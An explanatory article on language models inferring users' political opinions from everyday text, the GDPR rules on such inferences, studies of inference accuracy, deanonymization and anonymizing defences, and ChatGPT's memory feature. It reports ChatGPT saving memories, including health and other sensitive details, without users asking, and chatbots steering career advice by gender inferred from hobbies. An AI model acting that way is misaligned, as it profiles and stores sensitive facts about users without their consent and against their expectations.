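# Language models inferring users' political opinions and the limits set by data protection law

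## What it means to infer a political opinion, and what the GDPR says about it

A political inference is a conclusion about a person's political opinion drawn from data that do not state it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make such inferences from ordinary text, cheaply and about any number of people. A chatbot provider can keep the result and use it to shape what its users read. In Europe, this is subject to the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which gives political opinions special protection.

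### A conversation with no politics in it

Lena, an invented user, lives in Leipzig and spends an evening with a chatbot. She has just sold her car and asks how car-sharing contracts deal with scratches. She wants a vegan lasagne recipe for twelve people for her housing cooperative's summer party. She compares cargo bikes that carry two children, looks into the night train to Stockholm, and asks for podcasts for a long journey. She doesn't mention any political party, politician or election.

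Many readers will have guessed how she votes. They may be wrong, since a fussy guest and the price of petrol would explain half of the evidence. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has had ample opportunity to learn the same correlations that those readers relied on.

Several things can then happen, and the differences between them matter. The model forms the inference when its internal calculations represent Lena as probably green or left-leaning, even if nothing on her screen shows it. It uses the inference when that representation changes an answer, for example by filling her podcast list with climate journalism, where a user who had asked about diesel pick-ups and hunting licences would have got other suggestions. The service stores the inference when it saves the conclusion for later, for example in a profile that is fed into future conversations, as ChatGPT's memory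 feature does. The company may also pass the inference on to an advertiser or a campaign, so that people Lena has never dealt with have a view of her politics even though she never stated them.

A model can infer a user's political opinion without the inference affecting its answers, and a provider can use an inference during a single conversation and keep nothing afterward. A provider can also keep only a transcript that doesn't mention politics, and the model may make the same inference again each time it reads the transcript. Deleting a label that records the opinion would therefore change little if the transcript remained.

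Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, studied how the social network X recommends accounts to follow. The system stores no label such as "this user is conservative", but they found a direction in its numerical user profiles that reproduces users' positions between left and right. They also report that chatbots, including GPT-5, infer gender from the sports a user mentions and adjust career advice accordingly. For example, someone who does ballet is more likely than a wrestler to be advised to consider nursing instead of medicine. This result doesn't show that chatbots do the same with political opinions, but it does show that an everyday detail can affect the answer a user gets.

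### Who answers for the inference

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the person or body that decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The data subject is the person the data are about.

In Lena's case the controller is the chatbot's provider, since the provider decides what happens to her messages and for what purpose. Ruschemeier's *Generative AI and Data Protection* identifies OpenAI's Dublin office as the designated controller for ChatGPT. The regulation also covers providers with no European office if they offer services, including free ones, to people in the Union. If a newspaper puts a chatbot on its own website and rents the model behind it, the newspaper decides the purpose and would normally be the controller. The model company would then be its processor, at least until the company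 starts using the chats for its own purposes.

Suppose a campaign consultancy copies the public posts of 50,000 people in one town and has a language model sort the people by likely vote. None of them opened a chatbot. The consultancy is the controller because it chose the purpose and the means. In everyday speech it would be called a third party, but in the GDPR that term means someone who is not the data subject, the controller or a processor. Unlike Lena, who has an account, a settings page and a company to complain to, the people in the town have no dealings with the consultancy and may never learn that it exists.

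Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". According to recital 18, one of the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles, such activity has no connection to a profession or business, and examples include private correspondence and social networking. A man who pastes his future brother-in-law's posts into a chatbot out of curiosity is probably exempt, but a landlord who does the same to choose between tenants is not. Under the same recital, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for private processing, so a chatbot provider is not exempt even when the user is.

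### Personal data, processing and profiling

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (*CHAPTER I*, the opening articles as reproduced by the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority). An online identifier can be enough to make someone identifiable, so Lena could be identifiable even if she never typed her surname.

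A conclusion about a person is information relating to that person, even if she never supplied it. European regulators took this view before the GDPR came into application, when their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, prepared its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). *The Article 29 Working Party Releases Draft Guidelines on Profiling*, a summary of the draft by the law firm WilmerHale, records the view that profiling creates "new" personal data, derived or inferred, through a process that people often cannot see.

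Processing means any operation on personal data. The definition's examples include use, storage and disclosure, all of which could happen to Lena's inferred politics. Forming an inference is not listed, but the list is open-ended, and Ruschemeier reads the definition as broad enough to cover every stage of a model's life that involves personal data, from collecting training text, through training, to applying the finished model to a particular person. Lena's case belongs to that last stage. It is harder to say how far the definition covers the numbers inside a model while it composes a single reply, and the answer depends partly on technical evidence about what those numbers contain.

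Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, in particular to analyse or predict aspects such as health, personal preferences, interests, reliability or behaviour. Political opinion is not listed, but the words "in particular" show that the listed aspects are only examples. Recital 71 also names political opinion as one of the grounds on which profiling must not lead to discrimination.

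The consultancy is profiling under any interpretation. Whether the chatbot is profiling is less clear, because its provider may not have set out to evaluate Lena. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti distinguish active profiling, where a company deliberately sorts people into political categories, from passive profiling, where a system picks up people's politics as a by-product of doing something else well. The GDPR's text does not make this distinction.

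The GDPR allows profiling but requires a legal ground for it, as for any other processing. A stricter rule covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan, but would probably not cover a list of podcast recommendations.

### The ban in Article 9, and three ways past it

The GDPR lets a controller process most personal data if it has one of the accepted reasons. But Article 9(1) bans the processing of special-category data unless an exception applies. These are data "revealing" a person's political opinions, racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. The scope of this ban depends heavily on the word "revealing", which the Court of Justice of the European Union has read to include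 data from which an opinion has to be deduced.

The ban exists because people can be harmed when others know their politics. An employer or landlord can turn someone away over their politics and give another reason. A government can do much worse, as some European governments have; recital 158 of the GDPR provides for archives on "political behaviour under former totalitarian state regimes". A campaign that knows which way a voter leans can choose what to show that voter and what to leave out. In its draft guidelines on the targeting of social media users, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, raised concerns about people losing control over their data, discrimination and exclusion, and manipulation through misinformation, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on the targeting of social media users*.

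Article 9(2) contains ten exceptions, three of which could matter here. Most concern areas such as medicine, employment law and court proceedings, and have no bearing on chatbots or the profiling of strangers. One applies only to political parties and similar non-profit bodies, which may process data about their members and regular contacts.

A person can give explicit consent for one or more specified purposes. All consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Recital 32 rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes, but allows ordinary consent through conduct, such as choosing technical settings. Consent for special-category data must also be "explicit", which the regulation doesn't define but which is plainly a stricter standard. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Consent is also doubtful if a company requires it for a service that it could provide without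 the data. Lena, who is comparing cargo bikes, has not consented to anything concerning her politics. Her provider could ask for her consent, and would then have to tell her what it wanted to do and why. The consultancy would have to contact 50,000 people it doesn't know to ask for theirs.

The ban also does not apply to data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". The person must have published the data herself, so a newspaper report about someone's politics does not suffice, and the publication must be manifest. The law firm Bird & Bird relays an example from the Board in which an environmental organisation wants to reach members of a certain party, and a user's profile states that she is a member. The organisation might rely on this exception or on her explicit consent. By contrast, a user's remark that she has visited a place popular with followers of some religion would not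 generally count as special-category data on its own. That changes once somebody infers her religion from it. According to another firm, Mishcon de Reya, the Board also treats an assumption about a user's political association, based for instance on visits to a liberal or conservative page, as special-category data. The firm also reports that the Board sets a rather high threshold for "manifestly made public", to be judged case by case.

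Lena's chat is not public, so her provider cannot rely on this exception. The consultancy has a better argument, since its 50,000 people did publish their posts, but they did not publish the opinions the model inferred from them.

A substantial public interest can also lift the ban, but a company's own claim to serve one is not enough. Article 9(2)(g) requires a basis in Union or national law, and that law must be proportionate and contain safeguards for the people concerned. Under Recital 56, political parties may compile data on people's political opinions during elections on public-interest grounds, if they need to do so and suitable safeguards exist.

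In *GC and Others v CNIL*, a case about search engines that link to press articles containing sensitive data, the Court of Justice accepted that freedom of information could count as the required public interest. In *Using special categories of data for training LLMs*, the lawyers Moerel and Storm argue that the same reasoning should protect model providers when a chatbot answers questions about public figures. The European authorities' taskforce on ChatGPT was stricter and called for filtering sensitive data out before training. Moerel and Storm's argument would not cover Lena in any case, because she is not a public figure. They also doubt that there is a legitimate interest in including any personal data about non-public people in a chatbot's output.

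These rules are the current law. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that amendments were still under negotiation. A note from the Council of the European Union describes one of the Commission's proposals, which would add an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI development or operation even though the controller does not aim to process them.

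### Why "legitimate interests" do not lift the ban

A controller that relies on an exception under Article 9 also needs a legal basis under Article 6, which applies to all processing of personal data. Recital 51 confirms that this requirement continues to apply to the special categories. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that processing sensitive data requires both, as National Law Review's *CJEU rules processing sensitive data and compensation under GDPR* summarises the ruling. An employee of a German medical assessment service had brought the case over a report on his own health.

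A reason that is valid under one list is not necessarily valid under the other, even though the two lists look similar.

| Legal basis in Article 6(1) | Nearest exception in Article 9(2) |
|---|---|
| Consent | Explicit consent |
| Necessary for a contract with the person | None, apart from contracts with health professionals |
| Legal obligation | Obligations under employment and social security law |
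| Vital interests | Vital interests, if the person cannot give consent |
| Task in the public interest | Substantial public interest with a basis in law |
| Legitimate interests | None |

The basis in the bottom row, legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), is the most flexible and the important one for technology companies. The controller must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh it. Under Recital 47, this balance depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect when they hand over their data. Moerel and Storm consider legitimate interests the only basis potentially available for collecting training text from the open web, because a provider cannot ask everyone on the internet for consent. They note that a provider that incidentally collects political opinions also needs an Article 9 exception.

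The contract row matters nearly as much. A provider might argue that Lena signed up for a personal assistant, which has to adapt to its user. That argument could satisfy Article 6, but Article 9 has no contract exception that would cover data about her political opinions.

A controller that has both a legal basis and an exception must still comply with Article 5. It may process only the data necessary for a stated purpose, may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires, and must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Under Recital 47, direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, so a company might well be entitled to show Lena advertisements for cargo bikes because she asked about them. But if it classifies her as a likely Green voter to choose the advertisements, it also needs an exception under Article 9, however strong its commercial interest.

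## Guessing party support from forum posts

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that Facebook Likes were enough to predict many private traits. Their approach needed data on a large group of people whose traits the researchers already knew, and someone able to train a statistical model on it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues showed that an off-the-shelf language model removes both requirements. They gave nine models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses matching the labels the researchers had assigned by reading the profiles themselves. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, which is known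 for that manoeuvre.

Politics was not one of the eight attributes. It is also missing from the public dataset that Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. That dataset contains 7,823 comments by 300 invented people, because publishing real profiles would have raised legal and ethical problems. The two studies show that models pick up small clues, but not that they can tell how a person votes. An interest in cargo bikes changes the odds that someone supports a given party, but it doesn't point to one party the way a mention of a hook turn points to one city.

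### The Debate.org and Reddit experiment

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B could infer users' politics.

The researchers took some of their data from Debate.org, a site where two users argue for and against a proposition. They found 3,511 debaters who had named their party, 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats, and collected 22,265 of their arguments. Reddit users don't declare a party, so the researchers looked for people whose comments in r/Conservative or r/democrats, two partisan forums, had earned more upvotes than downvotes on average. They sampled 1,000 of these people from each forum and assumed that they supported the corresponding party. To test the assumption, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two forums and guessed each writer's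 side. They were right 85% of the time on average.

For each Reddit user, the team collected up to 100 recent comments, discarded those from the two partisan forums, and joined the rest into one text per forum. This left 1,992 users. The team asked the model whether the writer was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party, and how confident it was from 1 to 5. The prompt did not include "neither" or "impossible to tell" as possible answers.

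Lee and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For Republicans, precision is the share of people labelled Republican who actually are Republicans, and recall is the share of Republicans whom the model labels as such. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. The researchers calculate F1 for each party and average the two values. With two groups of equal size, random guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1. If the model does about equally well on both parties, the average is close to the share of correct answers.

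| What the classifier had to go on | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one text, any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one text, any topic | 0.619 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4o, one non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| Best conventional classifier, one non-political text | 0.612 | 0.579 |
| GPT-4o, all of a user's non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| The same after filtering out political content (half of the users) | 0.670 | 0.722 |

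Party support is hard to infer from a single text. GPT-4o was correct for about 65% of Debate.org texts, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and Llama did barely better than chance on Reddit. But GPT-4o's confidence ratings helped identify its more reliable guesses. Its accuracy was around 50% on the texts where its confidence rating was lowest and above 80% where it was highest.

The researchers combined each person's texts in three ways. A majority vote counts every text equally, and a confidence-weighted average gives more weight to texts the model was more confident about. The maximum-confidence method takes a vote among only the texts with that person's highest confidence rating. It did best in 10 of 12 comparisons. On Reddit, it used an average of only 2.4 of a person's 21 non-political texts and produced the 0.799 in the table.

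Lee and colleagues also trained ten conventional classifiers on labelled texts from the same sites. They describe the language models as far superior, but on single non-political texts the lead was small, and on Debate.org it was not statistically significant. The gap widened when the researchers combined each user's texts. For non-political Reddit texts, the best conventional classifier scored 0.619 per user and GPT-4o scored 0.693. (GPT-4o's score is lower here than in the table, probably because each round of this comparison tested only a fifth of the texts, leaving fewer per person.) Much of that gap came from the confidence ratings, since a plain majority vote gave GPT-4o only 0.642. Some conventional methods, such as logistic regression, also output probabilities that the researchers could have used as confidence ratings, so the comparison probably overstates the language models' advantage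 somewhat.

The difference in effort matters more than the difference in accuracy to anyone who wants to profile strangers. The conventional classifiers needed thousands of texts by people with known politics, while GPT-4o needed only a paragraph of instructions, which the campaign consultancy from the previous section could write in a few minutes.

### Which topics and words carry the signal

Posts about politics revealed the most about party support, with per-user scores for GPT-4o of 0.750 on Debate.org and 0.829 on Reddit. On Debate.org, religion came close at 0.742, followed by science at 0.698 and health at 0.687. Sports, music, fashion and films revealed less. The ranking was similar for both models and both sites, which suggests that it reflects the topics themselves. Scores also tended to be higher for topics whose language resembled that of political debate, and for topics that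 attracted the same people.

To find out which words mattered, the researchers averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all texts containing a given word. Average confidence was low for texts containing "penny", "foods" or "car" and high for those containing "tax", "abortion", "climate", "Tesla", "boomer" or "Taylor Swift". Democrats used some of the high-confidence words, such as "Taylor Swift", much more often than Republicans did. But Democrats and Republicans used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, so the model must also have drawn on what people wrote about these subjects, not just how often they used the words.

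The label "non-political" is questionable in the study by Lee and colleagues. They applied it to every text outside the category Politics. On Reddit, they had GPT-4o assign forums to categories from their descriptions, and it classed FOXNEWS as news, climateskeptics as science and MarchAgainstNazis as society. It is not hard to guess the politics of someone who posts in these forums.

The researchers therefore trained a separate classifier on half of the users to recognise political text, and removed anything it flagged from the non-political texts of the other half. GPT-4o's per-user score was then 0.670 on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit. Open political talk seems to explain part of the Reddit result, but well under half of the margin over chance. Some political text almost certainly remained, because the classifier's F1 score was 0.80 on Debate.org and only 0.67 on Reddit.

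Lena's questions to the chatbot resemble the less revealing forum posts. She asked about scratches on a shared car and a recipe for twelve, and wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Forum users mostly write to tell others what they think, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model can learn about people who only ask for help.

### Why many weak guesses add up

Suppose a model guesses correctly for 60% of texts, roughly GPT-4o's accuracy on a non-political Reddit text, and its errors are independent. With three texts from the same user, a majority vote is right if all three guesses are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which gives a total of 64.8%. With 21 texts the vote is right 83% of the time, and with 101 texts 98%.

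A person's posts are not independent evidence of which party they support. If a Democrat in rural Texas hunts, drives a pick-up and goes to a Baptist church, posts on any of these subjects would tend to make a model guess Republican, and a hundred more of them wouldn't correct the error.

In a variation of the example, three quarters of people are typical of their party. The model is right about 70% of their texts but only 30% of everyone else's, so on average it guesses correctly for 60% of texts (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). As texts accumulate, a majority vote over each person's texts settles on the right answer for typical people and the wrong answer for the others, so its accuracy never exceeds 75%.

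| Texts per person | Majority vote correct, independent errors | Majority vote correct, a quarter of people atypical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% |
| 21 | 83% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

The Reddit results look more like the right-hand column. For the half of users held out for the filtering test, GPT-4o scored 0.626 per text across all topics and 0.731 after a majority vote. Reddit users had about 23 texts each on average, and a majority vote over that many texts should have scored about 0.89 if the errors were independent. People with few texts may account for some of the shortfall, but correlated errors are probably the larger cause. The maximum-confidence method reached 0.850 on the same people. It benefits because a few texts are very revealing and most are close to noise.

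### What happens when supporters are rare

Lee and colleagues studied two groups of almost equal size. A European party may have the support of only one voter in ten, and at the same error rates, a larger share of positive results would then be wrong.

Suppose that 10% of the 50,000 people in the consultancy's town support a certain party, and that a classifier correctly identifies 80% of supporters and 80% of non-supporters. It flags 4,000 of the 5,000 supporters, but also 9,000 of the 45,000 non-supporters, so only about 31% of the 13,000 people on its list support the party. If half the town supported the party, 80% of the people on the list would be supporters. To reach 80% when only 10% of the town supports the party, the classifier would have to reduce the share of non-supporters it wrongly flags from 20% to about 2%.

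Whether a 31% hit rate is good enough depends on how the list is used. A campaign that would otherwise knock on doors at random would triple its hit rate by using the list, so it may be satisfied. A landlord who turned away everyone on the list would be wrong about the politics of more than two thirds of them.

### More parties, other countries and newer models

The people in the experiment were unusually easy to classify. They had either declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum, and they wrote in English about American life, where party and lifestyle are closely linked. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for the general population or for other countries.

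In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026) trained BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, to predict which of nine parties a speaker belonged to. They used speeches given in the Austrian parliament between 1996 and 2018 and tested the model on members whose speeches it had not seen. For the four largest parties, F1 was about 0.6 per speech and between 0.85 and 0.90 when they averaged over all of a member's speeches. The model did much worse on small parties, recognising only two of the twelve members of Team Stronach and none of the six from the Pilz list.

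Its mistakes often confused politically close parties. It assigned half of the sixteen members of the BZÖ, a breakaway from the right-wing FPÖ, to the FPÖ. It also misclassified a Social Democrat who had stood for the Greens three years before she entered parliament. Even a wrong guess about someone's party can therefore be informative about their outlook. But these were professional politicians speaking for their parties, and ordinary citizens discussing everyday topics such as food will be harder to classify.

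Evidence on ordinary people in a multi-party system comes from an Australian study of advertisements rather than posts. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) had volunteers record the advertisements Facebook showed them, then asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to infer which of five party options each of 891 people preferred. The model was right for up to 41.6% of them, against 20% for random guessing. This accuracy figure overstates the model's success because the sample was lopsided. Always naming the party most common nationally would have been right for only 3% of these volunteers. F1 is a better measure when groups differ so much in size, and the model's F1 was 0.258, not far above the 0.20 expected from random guessing.

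In the same study, GPT-5 identified the correct party in 25 of 100 single browsing sessions and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 31, compared with 32 for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash and an average of 25 for human readers. With so few cases these differences could be chance, but there is no sign that newer models do better at this. For gender, however, GPT-5 was right in 76 sessions and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60. The newer models did extract more from the advertisements, so the most likely explanation for the party results is that a handful of advertisements contains little evidence of party preference. Current models would probably beat the scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on forum posts, since both are several generations old, but only as far as the posts contain evidence of party preference.

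A model can also predict an election well while knowing very little about any particular voter. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) described 3,880 Czech survey respondents to four OpenAI models by age, education, district, income and six other characteristics, and asked how likely each person was to vote for each party in the 2021 election. The totals came close to the official result. Neruda and colleagues say they do not assume that the individual predictions are accurate, but hope that the errors cancel out. A model that gave every citizen the national vote shares would get the election exactly right but could not tell any two voters apart. This matters because companies attach such statistics to named individuals, as Austrian Post did with its party scores.

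*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested a situation closer to chatbot use. Scripted users told AI assistants their views on a political topic and later asked the assistants to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. The assistants treated the stated views as signs of a broader political identity, which is easier to infer from a political opinion than from a shopping list.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system that reads a person's Reddit history in batches and records whatever personal information it can infer, without a fixed list of attributes. It produced an average of 86 attributes per user, about 120 times faster than human profilers. Such a system could record a person's political views even if its operator hadn't asked for them.

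### Whether rewriting the text protects its author

Many forum users rely on pseudonyms for privacy, but that protection is weakening. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that matched pseudonymous profiles to other profiles of the same person using only their text. In the best case, it found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that precision. Someone who can link a pseudonym to a name can also link the named person to political opinions inferred from the posts.

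Another defence is to remove the revealing details. Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial tool that blanks out details such as places, dates, ages and organisations. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high given that the tool had removed the place names it detected. The tool helped most where people had stated a fact outright; across the attributes tested, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest items and by less than 8 on the hardest. Yukhymenko and colleagues saw the same pattern in their invented profiles, where GPT-4 could still infer about half of the locations.

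Newer methods use language models to rewrite the text. As *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) explains, one model edits the text, and a second acts as an attacker, trying to infer the author's attributes from the result. The first model then removes whatever revealed them, and the process repeats. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adds a step that identifies the revealing words and spells out the reasoning an attacker might follow, to guide the edits. Hiding more usually means losing more of the meaning, and *GRASP* (2026) trains a model to balance privacy against preserving meaning.

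That balance is probably harder to strike for politics than for the attributes *GRASP* gives as examples, which are age, gender, location and occupation. Changing "hook turn" to "turn" removes a clue to the author's location but leaves a complaint about the commute intact, whereas removing the opinion from a post about the minimum wage removes its point. GPT-4o did best when it relied on about two highly revealing texts per person, so someone who rewrites twenty posts may gain little if they leave one highly revealing post unchanged. Rewriting also doesn't change copies that others have already made.

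*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes the compromise of suppressing only the clues that the text's purpose doesn't depend on. Lena could ask for a lasagne recipe for twelve people without mentioning the housing cooperative, but she would still need to include the word "vegan".

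## What ChatGPT's memory stores and how it changes political answers

If Lena uses ChatGPT with its memory feature switched on, details from her questions about cargo bikes and vegan lasagne can reach the model again weeks later, when she asks it to explain a tax reform. The model then has something closer to a Reddit user's collected comments than to a single post, and GPT-4o was much better at inferring party support from the collected comments.

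### How a remembered detail reaches a new conversation

The model doesn't change while Lena chats with it. When she opens a new conversation, it draws on its training and any text the service places before her first message. ChatGPT's memory adds text about her there, and the model processes it together with her question.

Lena can write some of this text herself in custom instructions, a settings field where users tell ChatGPT about themselves or how it should answer. These instructions apply to every conversation. Saved memories are short notes that ChatGPT writes about the user, either on request or because a detail seems useful for later. In an example from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a user typed "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saved the note "User prefers work-life balance" without being asked.

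OpenAI began testing saved memories in February 2024. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on past chats from which it saved no memories. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* compares this to custom instructions, because ChatGPT may add relevant information from old conversations to new ones.

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes noticing by accident that ChatGPT's memory had affected a response. Willison asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume and got a picture with a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", a Californian town mentioned in earlier chats. ChatGPT was keeping a detailed summary of past conversations and inserting it into each new one. When Willison had ChatGPT print the summary, it covered programming, cooking and birdwatching, as well as discussions of local elections and a recurring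 interest in the carbon footprint of AI, aviation and electric vehicles. The published extracts don't name a party or a political opinion, but they include plenty of information that a model could use to guess one.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a more capable version of this system, announced in June 2026. A background process, also called Dreaming, reads across many chats and keeps updating an account of the user. For example, it changes a planned trip to Singapore to a past one after the date has gone by. Saved memories had relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. Dreaming also picks up what users mention in passing, as Lena did with every detail she gave. OpenAI lists being vegetarian as an example of a preference worth remembering. That is useful for suggesting recipes, but Lena's vegan lasagne was also one of the details that hinted at her vote.

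According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on a user's stored files and on connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a list of sources may appear below an answer. OpenAI warns that the summary is incomplete and that the list may not include everything that shaped the answer. If a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the information less often but keeps the source. To remove the information, she has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any other copy. If she turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in her history. A political label that Lena had deleted could come back this way.

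Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have memory features too. Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT because it had the feature first and is the most widely used.

### What OpenAI promised about sensitive information

OpenAI said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. It gave Axios the same assurance, which the news outlet recalled in *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). The promise was still on OpenAI's help pages when Dash and colleagues took screenshots of them on 23 January 2026. They also cite a leaked copy of ChatGPT's internal instructions, which barred it from saving data on matters such as race, religion or health without an explicit request.

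The promise no longer appears on the help page. OpenAI now tells users that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT", and recommends a temporary chat without personalization to anyone who wants to avoid that. Under OpenAI's health privacy policy, conversations that draw on a user's connected health accounts can also create memories if memory is on.

The old wording gave health as its example and didn't define "sensitive", so whether it covered politics was open to argument. The new wording makes users responsible for holding back what they don't want remembered. Someone about to type the name of a party can follow that advice, but it doesn't much help Lena, who never shared a political opinion and would have to work out which of her recipes and travel plans might suggest one.

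### What the saved memories of 65 people contained

OpenAI's promise was in force when ChatGPT saved the memories that Dash and colleagues examined. They recruited 80 regular users, most of them in the United States and Europe, who had requested copies of their data under the GDPR and donated their ChatGPT histories. ChatGPT saves memories through an internal tool called "bio", and the exported data include a record of each use. The researchers found 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the 80 users and traced each one to the message that triggered it.

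Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the researchers detected a request to remember or forget something. They conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. To detect requests, they searched for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", which would miss a request like "keep in mind that I'm vegan". The search terms they list are all English, while 30 of the 65 people mostly wrote in other languages, so the true share of requested entries may be somewhat higher. It is still unlikely to be high, since Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found signs of an explicit request in 0.6% of 12,112 entries from 766 users.

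Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label each entry using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data. The special-category entries came from 54% of participants. (This must mean 54% of the 65 people who had any entries, or about 35 people, because the same passage reports personal data for 91% of participants, and 91% of all 80 would be more than 65.) Health was by far the most common subject, appearing in 61% of the special-category entries. The remaining 56 or so, under 3% of all entries, were divided among the other special categories, which include political opinions, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Health entries could also mention politics, but saved political opinions were probably rare.

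GPT-4o's labels are not very reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 English entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. That average covers ordinary personal data as well as special-category data, so the reliability of the 7% figure is unknown. When a category is this rare, a few mistakes per hundred entries can change its size substantially. The figure for people is even more easily distorted by mistakes. Participants with entries had about 32 each, and if GPT-4o wrongly marked one in a hundred harmless entries as sensitive, more than a quarter of people with 32 harmless entries would have at least one false mark.

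For political inference, the method also errs in the other direction, by missing clues that are revealing only in combination. GPT-4o had to quote the words in each entry that contained the sensitive information, so a note that a user is comparing cargo bikes would pass as harmless, and so would a note about a vegan recipe, even if the same person had both. Garimella found that clues to identity accumulate in this way. A city, an employer or a spouse's first name reveals little alone, but a memory file that contains all of them may be enough to find the person.

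Most of the entries seem to record what users had told ChatGPT rather than conclusions it had drawn. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each entry with the user's history, and it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries came from uploaded files that weren't available to GPT-4o. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the reasonable guess that the user liked Nirvana. The paper's headline figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, is weaker evidence than it sounds because it measures how many of an entry's words occur anywhere in the user's history, and many common words will match in a long history. The figure falls to 47% when entries are compared with only the messages that triggered them.

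The study gives good evidence that ChatGPT kept sensitive facts without any visible request, but little evidence that it recorded political inferences. It covers only saved memories, not the summaries that ChatGPT compiles in the background. Those summaries now provide most of ChatGPT's memory and, unlike saved memories, are designed to draw many conversations together.

Memory files also contain information about other people. In a post presenting a quick first analysis with labels by GPT-5, Garimella found that the memories of 205 of the 766 users included identifying details about others, such as children, spouses, colleagues and former partners. ChatGPT could therefore store the opinion of someone who has never used it, because a relative complained about that opinion.

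### Rewriting a question before ChatGPT sees it

Dash and colleagues also propose a defence called Attribution Shield. It uses a smaller open model to predict what ChatGPT would save from a message, warns the user if the prediction contains sensitive data, and suggests a more impersonal version of the question. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The researchers taught the models with examples from only five users, either by retraining the model on about 87 examples or by putting ten in the prompt.

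The researchers tested the rewriting on about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to save something. GPT-4o judged that 94% of the retrained model's versions revealed less about the user than the originals, as did all of the versions from the model with examples in its prompt. Two of the researchers thought the answers remained equally useful in 87% and 91% of cases respectively.

But a question with fewer personal details can still reveal a lot about the user. People who ask how to quit cannabis are often asking for themselves, and the test didn't measure whether a model could still infer this. The tool should be good at removing statements such as "as a Green voter, I wonder whether…", but it would have changed little for Lena, because most of her questions were already impersonal. Her choice of topics might still reveal her political views, and she has to mention night trains to Stockholm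 to get an answer about them.

### Three invented users and eight questions

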